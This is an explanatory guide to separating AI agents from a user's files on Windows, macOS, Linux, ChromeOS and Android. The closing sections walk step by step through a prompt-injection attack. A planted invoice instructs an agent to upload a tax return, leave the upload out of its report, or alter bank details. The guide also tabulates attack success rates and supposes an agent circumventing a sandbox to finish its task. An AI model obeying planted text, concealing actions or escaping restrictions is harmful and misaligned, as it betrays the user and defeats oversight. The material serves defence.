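In macOS 27.2, one switch let an app control any other app, record the screen and send email. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that Apple is splitting this switch into two permissions, one for assistive technologies and one for automation tools. The user can restrict automation tools to chosen apps, so the electrician could let an agent control Preview and Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program, but not Mail.

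Full Disk Access has also become harder to grant by accident. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the default button now offers a choice of folders. To give an app full access, the user must click a red button for each type of data and then enter a password. Tsai, a Mac developer, complains that there is still no read-only option, which the Windows consent dialog also lacks.

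In the November beta, an app could not request specific folders, so it had to send the user to Settings with instructions. Within weeks, a newer beta let apps request specific sensitive folders, according to *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026). *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the new prompts show how many emails or messages the app could reach. A figure such as 9,000 emails may make a hurried user stop, though nobody seems to have tested this.

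Apps keep their existing permissions after an update to macOS 27.3. If the electrician gave an agent Full Disk Access in the summer, they should turn it off and grant the agent narrower access.

**Other apps' data** has more protection in macOS 27 than before. According to Apple's release notes, quoted in Tsai (2026), macOS denies an app access to the data containers of other developers' apps by default, without showing a prompt. The protection is uneven. In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai reports that macOS blocked the command-line app Terminal from opening the Firefox browser's profile folder, but not the folder of MacPass, a password manager.

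**Agents that run in Terminal** need particular care because macOS usually applies the permissions of the app that launched a command-line tool to the tool itself, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026). If the electrician once gave Terminal Full Disk Access to run a backup script, a coding agent started there has it too.

None of these permissions creates a second account or desktop, and Google's Gemini app does without both. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) announced on 19 November that Gemini could operate apps and websites. It does so in a background window, according to *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You* (Levytam, 2026). The electrician should therefore be able to carry on with a quote while Gemini works, but the app still has access to the electrician's account.

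Another Gemini feature, Spark, can do almost the same job the electrician needs done. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* describes sorting the PDFs in Downloads and building a budget spreadsheet from saved invoices. The user links the folders Spark may see and can unlink them later, according to MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026). The electrician could link one folder holding the 40 invoices. But the Gemini app manages the list of linked folders, and macOS may have given the app wider access. The spreadsheet is stored in Google Workspace, Google's online office service, so the amounts also leave the Mac.

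Apple's assistant, Siri, can use App Intents, which are actions that an app's developer declares in advance. NowSecure's *App Intents, Siri AI and the New iOS 27 Attack Surface* (2026) compares them to programming interfaces that the system can discover and call. Like the tools in a Windows agent connector, App Intents limit what the assistant can request, but they do not give Siri its own workspace.

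### A second account on a Mac

The electrician can create an account for the agent by hand:

1. In System Settings, open Users & Groups and add a standard account.
2. Create a folder in /Users/Shared and copy the 40 invoices and the spreadsheet into it.
3. Select the folder, choose Get Info, give the new account "Read & Write" access and set "everyone" to "No Access". Apply the change to the enclosed items.
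4. Switch to the new account, install the agent and grant it the permissions it needs. Some require an administrator's password.
5. Start the job, then copy the results back and empty the folder.

This protects the other files in Documents because macOS checks ordinary file permissions as well as its privacy settings. In an October 2026 article, The Eclectic Light Company stressed that Full Disk Access cannot override file permissions. Even if the electrician grants the agent too much access in step 4, its account still cannot open the electrician's Documents folder. Files saved at the top level of a Mac home folder are less safe because other accounts can often read them.

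macOS has traditionally stored Accessibility and Screen Recording decisions for the whole Mac. If the electrician later opens the same agent from their own account, it may already have permission to see and click there.

This arrangement works less well when the agent needs to use the desktop. With fast user switching, both accounts can stay signed in and keep their programs running, but the monitor shows only one account at a time. An agent may be unable to take screenshots or click while its desktop is off the monitor, so the electrician should test this before relying on it. If it fails, they have to leave the Mac to the agent for half an hour. Someone with two Macs can use Screen Sharing to sign in to the agent's account from the other Mac, which gives that account its own virtual display.

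### Restricting a script with Seatbelt

Seatbelt is the informal name of the sandbox built into macOS, which MXC uses for process isolation on Macs. The rules go in a text file called a profile. This one suits the script that renames the invoices:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny network*)
(deny file-write*)
(deny file-read-data (subpath "/Users"))
(allow file-read-data
  (subpath "/Users/electrician/InvoiceScript")
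  (subpath "/Users/electrician/InvoiceStaging"))
(allow file-write*
  (subpath "/Users/electrician/InvoiceStaging")
  (literal "/dev/null"))
```

Later rules override earlier ones. The profile first allows everything, then blocks the network, all changes to files and the contents of every home folder. The last two rules make exceptions for the script, which the program can only read, and for the staging folder, which it can change. If the electrician saves the profile as `invoice.sb` in the staging folder, this command run from there starts the job:

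```
sandbox-exec -f invoice.sb node /Users/electrician/InvoiceScript/sort.js
```

The script can open the 41 copied files but not the originals. Because the profile allows everything it doesn't explicitly deny, the script can still read an external drive or get another program to act for it. A company selling an invoice app should start from `(deny default)` and allow only what the script needs, which takes much longer to get right. Apple has marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated for years, although developers still use it.

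Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, does little to isolate an agent that works by clicking on the screen. If a Seatbelt profile blocks access to the screen, the agent cannot work. If the profile allows access and the user has granted the Screen Recording permission, the agent can see the user's own windows.

### Building a workspace on Linux

Linux can keep a second account's desktop running out of sight, so it can come closer to the Windows workspace than a Mac can. On Debian or Ubuntu, with a lightweight desktop such as Xfce and the remote-display program TigerVNC installed, the electrician could enter:

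```
sudo useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash agent
sudo install -d -o electrician -m 700 /srv/invoices
cp ~/Downloads/scan*.pdf ~/Documents/accounts.ods /srv/invoices/
setfacl -R -m u:agent:rwX /srv/invoices
sudo -iu agent vncserver :2 -localhost yes -geometry 1280x800
```

The first line creates an account called "agent". The second creates a folder that only the electrician can open, and the third copies in the 40 invoices and the spreadsheet. The fourth adds the agent to the access control lists of the folder and the files. The copying has to come first because `setfacl -R` changes only what is already in the folder. If the electrician adds another invoice later, they need to run the fourth line again.

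The last line starts a second display server, the program that draws windows and passes clicks to them. It asks for a password the first time. The electrician then opens `localhost:2` in a VNC viewer, which shows the agent's desktop in a window, and starts the agent there. They can minimize the viewer while the agent keeps working, or click in it to take over. Details vary by distribution, and some desktops need extra configuration.

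A second display matters most on computers that use X11, the older Linux display system, because any program with access to an X11 display can generally capture its windows and record keystrokes. In Wayland, the newer system, a program called a compositor normally keeps apps from accessing one another's windows. An agent can also have its own Wayland compositor, such as Weston, instead of an X11 server.

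Either way, the agent's account should have no access to the electrician's display. The command `xhost +`, which some online guides suggest when a program cannot open a window, would undo this separation by letting every account on the PC connect to the user's X11 display.

The electrician should also check their home folder, because some older Linux installations let other accounts read it. The command `chmod 700 ~` blocks that access. An administrator can stop the agent and everything it has started by running `sudo pkill -KILL -u agent`.

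**Bubblewrap** adds tighter limits on code that the model writes. It uses namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. If that view leaves out the folder of tax returns, the program can't see that the folder exists, whereas a file permission would only block access to it. MXC uses Bubblewrap on Linux. Many PCs already have it because Flatpak, a common format for desktop apps, also uses it.

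With the script saved as `/srv/sort.js`, the electrician could run it like this:

```
sudo -u agent bwrap \
  --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /srv/sort.js /sort.js \
  --bind /srv/invoices /invoices --chdir /invoices \
  node /sort.js
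```

Bubblewrap starts with an empty file system. Each `--ro-bind` adds a file or folder that the script can only read, and `--bind` adds the invoice folder, which the script can change. `--unshare-all` gives the script separate namespaces, including one for the network that has no outside connection. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict the kind of namespace Bubblewrap needs, so an administrator may have to allow its use first.

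An agent that needs the internet and a display cannot run under this command. A sensible arrangement is to run the agent in its own account, with its own display, and to use Bubblewrap only for the scripts it generates.

### Chromebooks and Android's virtual display

Google does not appear to offer a separate account and desktop for agents on ChromeOS. The nearest substitute is the Linux development environment, which runs in a virtual machine once the user turns it on in Settings. Programs there cannot open the Chromebook's own files until the user shares a folder. The electrician would put copies of the invoices in a folder called InvoiceStaging, right-click it in the Files app and choose "Share with Linux". The agent would find the folder at `/mnt/chromeos/MyFiles/InvoiceStaging`.

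A script can then do the job. An agent that works by clicking can operate Linux apps but not the Chromebook's browser or Android apps. Its windows appear among the electrician's unless the electrician sets up a second display, as on any other Linux system. Schools and employers often turn off the Linux environment.

Android has a separate display designed for agents. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework in which an assistant opens apps on a virtual display in the background, takes screenshots, and sends taps, swipes and text. It works as follows:

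1. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, which it uses one after another. Android allows one active session at a time.
2. Android asks the user whether the assistant may automate those apps.
3. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on the virtual display.
4. The assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a payment, or the user can take over.

Only an assistant preloaded by the device's maker can do this, because it needs the privileged permission `ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL`. A user cannot install an agent from a small software company and give it the same power. *Android Intelligent OS Core Modules* (utzcoz, 2026) traces the framework through Android's code and identifies a virtual device with its own display and input devices. The code also includes AppFunctions, a separate way to call actions that apps provide.

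The virtual display does not come with a separate account. Google explains that the assistant works with the apps' "existing local data and context", so it can use any app that the electrician has signed in to. An Android assistant could therefore email the finished spreadsheet to the accountant without anyone signing it in, whereas an agent in a new Windows account would have to be signed in first. The Android assistant could also read whatever else is in the mailbox. Users limit this access by choosing apps, and Google promises in *Android’s Agentic Future* that Gemini can reach only those they allow.

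An assistant handling the invoices might need a file manager, a PDF viewer and a spreadsheet, which is within the limit of six apps. But Computer Control has no setting to restrict the assistant to certain folders, so if the file manager shows all 12,000 files, the assistant can access all of them.

Users can follow an agent's work more easily on Android than on the other systems. Gemini shows a live view of the virtual display, and Android displays a notification that the user cannot dismiss while Gemini is working. Google also plans to list the assistants that were active in the previous 24 hours and the apps they used. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* still calls monitoring the most important protection and advises against using the feature for sensitive information. Users can always allow the feature, be asked every time or refuse it.

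The electrician probably cannot use Computer Control on a computer yet. In June 2026, Google's instructions listed only Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones, in the United States and Korea, and gave rides, food and groceries as the typical tasks. Google (2026) had said in February that it hoped to reach more device makers with Android 17. The computers most likely to get it are Googlebooks, the laptops Google designed to work closely with Android phones. The first were due on 4 October, according to *Google's pitch for Googlebooks* (Ingraham, 2026), but it is unclear whether they support Computer Control.

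The table compares the arrangements for the invoice job, with the Windows agent workspace for reference.

| Arrangement | Separate account | Separate desktop | Folder scope | Visible activity | Effort to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace | Yes | Yes | Six known folders together, or one shared by hand | Progress in Copilot; user can take over | One setting and a consent dialog |
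| macOS permissions | No | No | Protected folders chosen separately; no read-only option | Depends on the agent's app | A few prompts |
| Second macOS account | Yes | Yes, but clicking may fail off the monitor | One shared folder | Switch accounts, or watch from another Mac | Five manual steps |
| macOS Seatbelt | No | No | Any folder, including read-only | Script's text output | Writing and testing a profile |
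| Second Linux account and display | Yes | Yes | One shared folder | Agent's desktop in a window | Several commands and some troubleshooting |
| Linux Bubblewrap | Only if combined with a second account | No | Any folder, including read-only | Script's text output | One long command |
| ChromeOS Linux environment | Separate Linux account in a virtual machine | Only if the user adds one | Folders the user shares | Linux windows on the user's screen | One setting and a shared folder |
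| Android Computer Control | No | Yes | None; the user chooses apps | Live view and a permanent notification | A consent dialog, on supported devices |

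## Judging how strong the separation is

When Microsoft announced the agent workspace, it said the workspace was "built on recognized security boundaries" that it would defend under its long-standing servicing criteria. A security boundary is a separation whose breach the vendor commits to treat as a vulnerability and fix. The criteria list these boundaries for Windows, so they show which parts of the separation between the user and the agent Microsoft has promised to fix if breached.

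### The boundaries Microsoft names

Microsoft last revised its Security Servicing Criteria for Windows on 20 May 2026. The document names ten boundaries, six of which matter for agents:

| Boundary | What should be impossible | Example from the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| User | One user accesses or tampers with another user's code or data without authorization | The agent account opens the electrician's browser profile |
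| Session | One user's logon session accesses or tampers with another's without authorization | The agent takes a screenshot of the electrician's desktop |
| Process | An unauthorized program accesses or tampers with another program's code or data | The agent reads a password from the memory of the electrician's browser |
| Kernel | A program without administrator rights accesses or tampers with the kernel | The agent's script switches off permission checks |
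| App container | A contained program reaches beyond what its container allows | A script running in MXC opens the tax returns |
| Virtual machine | One Hyper-V virtual machine accesses or tampers with another's code or data | A script in one virtual machine reads files in a second |

The last definition covers only attacks between virtual machines. Microsoft also pays bug bounties for ways to get from a virtual machine to the host in Hyper-V, its hypervisor, so it evidently treats those as vulnerabilities too.

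If a reported flaw violates the goal of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for supported versions of Windows "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, it will normally consider fixing the flaw only in a later version. These criteria set no deadline and let Microsoft make exceptions. They are a public statement of intent, and the electrician could not enforce them like a warranty.

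Whether an agent has breached the separation often depends on what it was authorized to open. If it opens tax returns in a private folder that nobody shared with it, it has crossed the user boundary. There is no breach if the returns are in Documents and the user has approved access to the known folders, or if they are in a folder that every signed-in account can open, such as C:\Tax.

The criteria do not make clear whether Microsoft would call the folder-sharing weakness in MXC's June preview a breach. The agent account had permission to open the extra subfolders, but only because of a fault in Windows.

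Neither the agent workspace nor MXC is on the list, and Microsoft considers a component a boundary only if it is listed. Microsoft introduced MXC two weeks after the last revision, which may explain its absence. It had announced the workspace seven months earlier. Microsoft's Windows security book repeats the promise about the workspace but doesn't identify the boundaries either.

The criteria most likely mean that Microsoft will fix flaws in the user and session boundaries beneath the workspace, but not in every feature built on top of them. A flaw that let the agent read the electrician's private files should qualify for a fix, while an error in Copilot's progress display probably would not. The criteria refer to "currently supported versions of Windows", so it is unclear how they apply to preview builds.

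The electrician might try to strengthen the separation with Controlled Folder Access, a Windows feature that stops suspicious programs from changing files in chosen folders. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, meaning extra protection that it does not plan to fix every time someone bypasses it. But Microsoft does intend to fix flaws in ordinary file permissions that let an account open a file without authorization. Moving the tax returns to a private folder is therefore a better first step than turning on Controlled Folder Access.

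### The MXC warning and version 1.0

In June 2026, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary and acknowledged that the kit sometimes produced overly permissive policies. Some developers passed the warning on to their users. Crabbox, which built an MXC option for the preview, states in its *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider* that the option is not yet a security boundary fit for production.

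Microsoft removed the warning before version 1.0, but removing a warning is a weaker assurance than a promise. The release post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says that containment "is designed to prevent" forbidden operations. This wording describes the purpose of containment but does not commit Microsoft to fixing failures. CodeReport Global cautions that Microsoft's description of the release is not an independent security certification.

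A developer can still work out which boundary in the servicing criteria each container relies on. The status column is based on CodeReport Global's summary of Microsoft's October documentation.

| Container on Windows | Boundary it relies on | Status in October 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | App container | Supported from Windows 11 24H2 | Whether the developer's policy is too broad |
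| Session isolation | User and session | Listed, apparently no longer as experimental | What rights Windows gives the agent account |
| Windows Sandbox | Virtual machine | Not in the summary | Whether one job's files remain for the next |
| Linux containers | Virtual machine | Listed, apparently no longer as experimental | How well the network rules hold |
| Micro-VMs | Virtual machine | Experimental | How the design will change before release |

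The summary contains no separate promise to service any of the five. The safest assumption is that Microsoft will treat a failure as a vulnerability only if it also breaks a boundary in the criteria. Those criteria cover Windows, so they do not apply when MXC uses macOS's built-in sandbox or Linux namespaces.

Some MXC rules can fail without any breach because the container was never able to enforce them. Holmwood found that the June preview could not filter connections by website name on a Mac. If a developer listed one permitted site, MXC allowed connections to every site. For Linux containers on Windows, it placed the filter inside the container with the code it was supposed to restrict, which makes the filter easier to tamper with than one outside.

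The preview's clipboard and window restrictions were better supported. Windows itself enforced them, and Microsoft wrote a test program that ran inside a container and checked that forbidden operations failed. That is useful evidence that the restrictions worked as designed, though Microsoft chose both the design and the tests.

### The argument from the shared kernel

The main objection to relying on a separate account has four premises:

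1. The agent's session and the user's session share a kernel and many system services.
2. Researchers regularly find flaws in this shared software that let a standard account gain more rights.
3. A hostile program can end up running under the agent account.
4. A program with enough rights can read other accounts' files and interfere with their sessions.

A hostile program in the agent account may therefore reach the user's data, even if the user never shared it.

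**The first premise** is a fact about how Windows works. Since Vista, Windows has run services in a separate session, session 0. Microsoft's *Impact of Session 0 Isolation on Services and Drivers in Windows* explains that this protects them from attacks that begin in application code. Programs in other sessions still have to send requests to those services. For example, if the electrician and the agent both print an invoice, the same print service handles both jobs.

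Many services have more rights than either the user's account or the agent's, so a flaw in a service can be as serious as a flaw in the kernel. The component that creates agent accounts and shares folders with them deserves particular attention because it works with both accounts. The MXC code that Holmwood studied did not include it.

Microsoft's servicing criteria do not count Windows Server Containers, which share the host's kernel, as a security boundary. Microsoft advises against using them to separate tenants who may attack one another and recommends containers with Hyper-V isolation instead. Under the same criteria, the normal user boundary still applies to a program running under an unprivileged account. An agent that runs code influenced by a document from a stranger, such as an invoice, is closer to a hostile tenant than to a family member with an account on the PC.

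Years of security updates support **the second premise**. The security company BeyondTrust counted 490 elevation-of-privilege flaws across Microsoft's products in 2023 and 554 in 2024. These totals include products other than Windows, and some of the flaws need an unusual configuration or rights that an agent account would not have. Even if only one in ten of the 2024 flaws were usable from a standard account on an ordinary PC, that would be about one a week.

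A count like this covers only the flaws that people found and reported. It can rise because researchers search harder, and each fix removes a flaw that attackers might otherwise have used. The figures show that such flaws are common, but not how likely an attacker is to exploit one on the electrician's PC on a given day.

**The third premise** can be true even if Windows has no flaws. The agent account can use the internet and run programs, so the agent might download a PDF converter that contains malware or follow a prompt injection and run an attacker's script.

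**The fourth premise** follows from the power of administrators, who, according to the servicing criteria, control a device's security and can disable its protections. If a hostile program gained that power, access control lists would no longer keep it out of the electrician's files. Encrypting saved passwords would offer limited help while the electrician was signed in, since the program could interfere with the browser that decrypts them.

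An agent is unlikely to exploit such a flaw by accident. If it tries to open the wrong folder, Windows denies access, and the agent will most likely stop, ask for help or look for another copy of the file. To get past the refusal, it would need code that exploits a specific flaw in that version of Windows.

The reply is weaker against an attacker, who can write the exploit in advance so that the agent only has to run it, which takes no more skill than opening any other program. The reply also becomes less reassuring as models get better at escaping from sandboxes. A capable, persistent agent might look for a way around a restriction to finish its task, even if no attacker tells it to.

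The argument is therefore a valid warning about hostile code, but a separate account still offers some protection. Malware that the agent ran would have to exploit a security flaw before it could read the electrician's browser data, which it could otherwise read immediately. Each additional step gives antivirus software and security updates another chance to stop it.

Installing updates promptly makes that step harder. Suppose one usable flaw becomes public each month, along with its fix. A user who installs each update after ten days is exposed to known flaws for 120 days a year. Installing them after two days reduces that to 24. Updates cannot protect against flaws that attackers find before Microsoft does.

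The choice of container also changes the risk. Process isolation can block a script's access to the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics, so the script can't exploit flaws there. An agent that works by clicking needs that access, so it can't be blocked. But a script that escapes from process isolation is already running under the electrician's account and can open the electrician's files. A script that escaped only from the agent's session would still be running under an account that has no right to open them.

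An attacker inside a virtual machine would normally need to exploit another flaw to reach the host, but the virtual machine cannot protect host files that the user shares with it.

### Lessons from Administrator Protection

Administrator Protection, another Windows feature, also relies on a separate account, and outside researchers have studied it closely. When an administrator approves a task such as installing a driver, the older User Account Control (UAC) gives the program more rights but keeps it in the same account. Administrator Protection instead runs the program under a hidden administrator account with its own profile.

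Microsoft presented this arrangement as a security boundary. In its servicing criteria, the company gives UAC the lower status of defence in depth and does not promise to fix bypasses.

James Forshaw, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, examined preview versions of Administrator Protection and in January 2026 reported nine ways to gain administrator rights without the user's approval. Microsoft fixed all nine, some before it released the feature and the rest in later security updates. Five involved the special access that Windows gives accessibility tools, such as screen readers, so they can work with the windows of programs that have higher privileges. Microsoft turned the feature off in December 2025 because of an app compatibility problem, which Forshaw thought was probably unrelated to the flaws he reported.

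A separate account did not prevent these flaws, because Windows still had to let the two accounts work together. The agent workspace has its own connections between accounts. The electrician can take over the agent's desktop, Windows can share folders with the agent account, and the Settings connector can change the appearance of the electrician's desktop. Each connection has to allow some requests and block others.

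The comparison has limits. Administrator Protection puts programs from both accounts on the same desktop, while the workspace gives the agent a separate one, so the problem with accessibility tools should not carry over directly. The hidden account in Administrator Protection also has more rights than the user's everyday programs, whereas an agent account should have fewer. Even so, one researcher found nine flaws in Administrator Protection, which is a security feature, and a similar study of the workspace would probably find some too.

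The agent workspace is missing from the criteria's list of boundaries, but that does not prove that Microsoft would ignore a way out of the workspace. Administrator Protection is not on the list either, yet Microsoft fixed every bypass that Forshaw reported.

Independent work on agent isolation has been less thorough. Origin examined how Windows runs agent connectors, and Holmwood documented how MXC builds its containers, "not whether it holds". InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) summarized Microsoft's design. None of the three reports an attempt to break out of the agent workspace, so they don't show how well it would withstand one.

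A useful test would run a hostile program in the agent account and check whether it could reach the user's private files and session. It would also cover the services that create the account, share folders and handle a takeover. The current evidence for the workspace consists mainly of its design, Microsoft's promise and the long use of the Windows user and session boundaries.

### A checklist for one's own PC

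The following checks can find mistakes in how a PC is set up, but not unknown flaws in Windows. The electrician should first give the agent a harmless task, such as listing the files in Downloads, then take over its desktop and open the Command Prompt. Commands typed there run under the agent account. If the desktop offers no Command Prompt, the electrician can still do the checks that use their own account.

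**1. Account rights.** Enter these commands on the agent's desktop:

```
whoami
whoami /groups
whoami /priv
```

The first command should print a different name from the electrician's. The later checks use the name it prints. The list of groups should include `BUILTIN\Users` but not `BUILTIN\Administrators`. An Administrators entry is a warning even if it is marked "Group used for deny only", because it means the account belongs to an administrator.

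The third command lists privileges, which are rights that apply across the PC. `SeBackupPrivilege` can let a program read files regardless of their access control lists, and `SeDebugPrivilege` can let it open programs that belong to other accounts. A standard account should have neither. If either appears, it would be safer to stop using the agent and find out why.

**2. Readable folders.** The electrician can use their own account to create a text file containing a harmless word in each of the places below, and set the agent to "Never allow" in Settings. On the agent's desktop, they can then try to display each file's contents by running `type` followed by the file's full path.

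| Location of the test file | Expected result | What to do if private files are readable |
|---|---|---|
| A new folder in the electrician's profile | Access denied | Check the folder's Security tab for an entry that admits the agent |
| Documents | Access denied | Look for an old grant to the agent account |
| A new folder directly on C: | Probably readable | Move private files into the profile |
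| C:\Users\Public | Readable | Keep only files there that anyone may see |
| A second internal drive | Depends on its permissions | Restrict the folder to the electrician's account |
| A USB stick that uses exFAT | Readable | Unplug it before starting the agent |

If Windows cannot find a file, the electrician should check the path before counting the result as a pass, because a misspelled path also prevents the file from opening. They should also try to change each readable file, since some folders allow reading but not writing.

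**3. Reachable services.** To find programs that the agent could connect to, the electrician can run this PowerShell command as an administrator:

```
Get-NetTCPConnection -State Listen |
  Select-Object LocalAddress, LocalPort,
    @{n='Program'; e={(Get-Process -Id $_.OwningProcess).ProcessName}}
```

An address of `127.0.0.1` or `::1` means the program accepts connections only from the same PC, including connections from the agent's session. Many entries, such as `svchost`, belong to Windows. The entries to look into are databases, file-sharing tools and remote-control programs that the electrician installed. Each should require a password, and the electrician can close any that doesn't before starting the agent.

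Another useful test is to try opening any network storage drive from the agent's desktop. The command does not list every way Windows services accept requests from programs, so the agent may be able to reach many services even if the list is short.

**4. Patch level.** Users can install all available updates through Windows Update in Settings, then restart the PC. Microsoft usually releases security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. An update waiting for a restart may not yet protect the PC, and users may be tempted to postpone the restart while the agent's session is open.

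Drivers and programs that run as services also need updates, because they often have more rights than a standard account. People on Insider builds should check that their build still receives fixes. If a serious flaw is public and has no fix yet, the simplest precaution is to leave the agent off until one is available.

**5. Clean-up.** Before the first job, the electrician can save a list of accounts and profile folders in PowerShell:

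```
Get-LocalUser | Select-Object Name, SID | Out-File before.txt
Get-ChildItem C:\Users -Force | Select-Object Name |
  Out-File before.txt -Append
```

After the job, they should close the Copilot conversation and run the commands again with `after.txt` in place of `before.txt`. This command then shows the differences:

```
Compare-Object (Get-Content before.txt) (Get-Content after.txt)
```

The symbol `=>` marks lines that appear only in the later list. Windows may keep the agent account for another job, so its presence is not necessarily a fault. But the account should have no running programs in Task Manager, no unexpected entries in Task Scheduler and no access to folders the electrician meant to stop sharing. The agent's profile may contain copies of invoices, so an administrator should check it before assuming the job left nothing behind.

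**Checks for developers.** A company that uses MXC can build similar checks into its product. CodeReport Global describes the kit's platform check as only a first step and recommends testing on the exact operating system and container that customers will use. For the invoice app, the company could keep its policy in a variable called `policy` and run this before the real script:

```
const allowed = await mxc.run({
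  ...policy,
  command: 'cmd /c type C:\\Users\\Electrician\\InvoiceStaging\\test.txt'
});
const forbidden = await mxc.run({
  ...policy,
  command: 'cmd /c type C:\\Users\\Electrician\\BoundaryTest\\test.txt'
});

if (allowed.exitCode !== 0 || forbidden.exitCode === 0) {
  throw new Error('The container did not enforce the expected limits');
}
```

Both test files must exist. The first command should succeed because the policy permits the staging folder, and the second should fail. Testing only the forbidden file would be misleading because the command would also fail if the container could not start `cmd`. The company should add a similar pair of tests for network access and repeat them after each Windows or MXC update.

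## When the agent is misled inside its permissions

A misled agent can leak the electrician's tax returns without exceeding its account's permissions. If the electrician has approved access to the known folders and the returns are in Documents, the agent can open them. If it also has an internet connection, it can upload them. Windows permission checks would not block either action, because the agent's account is allowed to do both.

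An agent misled within its permissions is an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate rights by someone who lacks them. A separate account limits which files the agent can open, but not whose instructions it follows after opening them. Removing the agent's rights would prevent this, but it needs them for its task, such as sorting invoices.

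To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads text the attacker wrote, has access to private data and has a way to send it out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, and the invoice job has all three elements. To damage files, an attacker needs only an agent that reads the planted text and has permission to change the files.

### One planted invoice, step by step

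Suppose the twenty-third invoice comes from a company the electrician has never dealt with. It contains a request below the total, in white text on the white page, for whoever processes the invoice to upload last year's tax return to a web address "for verification".

| Step | What happens | Control that could intervene | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrival | The electrician saves the invoice in Downloads | The electrician could set aside invoices from strangers | It looks normal, and antivirus software mainly looks for harmful code |
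| 2. Opening | The agent opens the PDF | File permissions | The job requires this file |
| 3. Reading | The text reaches the model | A filter in the agent's app, or the model's training | Attackers reword the text until it works |
| 4. Searching | The agent finds the tax return in Documents | File permissions or a container policy | The electrician has shared the whole folder |
| 5. Sending | The agent uploads the return | A network rule or an approval request | The agent may need the internet, and Copilot may not recognize the upload as sensitive |
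| 6. Finishing | The agent completes the job and reports success | A log, or the electrician's own check | The attacker already has the file |

File permissions can help only at the fourth step. The agent must be able to open the invoice, so Windows cannot keep the planted text away from the model. Windows could stop the search for the tax return, but only if the electrician had kept the returns out of the shared folders.

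At the third step, the app can label the invoice as untrusted, and developers train models to ignore commands in such material. But the model still has to read the invoice to find the date and the amount. Software that extracts text from a PDF also picks up white text on a white page. An agent that works from screenshots will probably miss that text, so an attacker might instead use small grey print that looks like payment terms. Microsoft warns that planted text can also appear in an app's interface. In this job, even a file name could contain it.

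The planted text may also include an instruction to leave the upload out of the agent's final report. If the agent complies, the electrician will come back to 40 renamed invoices and a complete spreadsheet, with no sign that anything else happened.

If the spreadsheet lists suppliers' bank details, an attacker could use the planted text to ask the agent to replace the account number of the electrician's usual wholesaler with their own. This attack would not need the search or the upload. The agent has to be able to edit the spreadsheet, so file permissions would not prevent the change, and neither would cutting off the internet. The next time the electrician paid the wholesaler, the money would go to the attacker.

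### How often these attacks succeed

AI companies and security firms test agents by planting instructions in tasks and counting how often the agents follow them. In August 2025, Anthropic ran 123 such tests on its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them.

Agents that click through a graphical interface still resisted attacks poorly in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Citing the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on such an agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, so the same model can be much safer in one setting than in another.

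Later models did better in their developers' tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attacks' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's rules, from indirect ones, such as the planted invoice, which hide instructions in material the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

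The most useful figures for the newest models come from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the AI security company PromptArmor with results from November 2026. PromptArmor added attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and tested whether an attacker could achieve goals such as stealing data or running ransomware.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Defences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
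| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic, August 2025 | 123 cases | None added | 23.6% |
| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic, August 2025 | 123 cases | Anthropic's safeguards | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, graphical interface, February 2026 | 1 | None added | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same test | 200 | None added | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same test | 200 | Anthropic's safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks, August 2026 | Average over attempts | Unclear | 3.77% |
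| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, browser, 2026 | 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor, November 2026 | 5 runs per case | None listed | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor, November 2026 | 5 runs per case | None listed | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor, November 2026 | 5 runs per case | None listed | 10.0% |
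| Muse Wonder | PromptArmor, November 2026 | 5 runs per case | None listed | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | PromptArmor, November 2026 | 5 runs per case | None listed | 50.0% |

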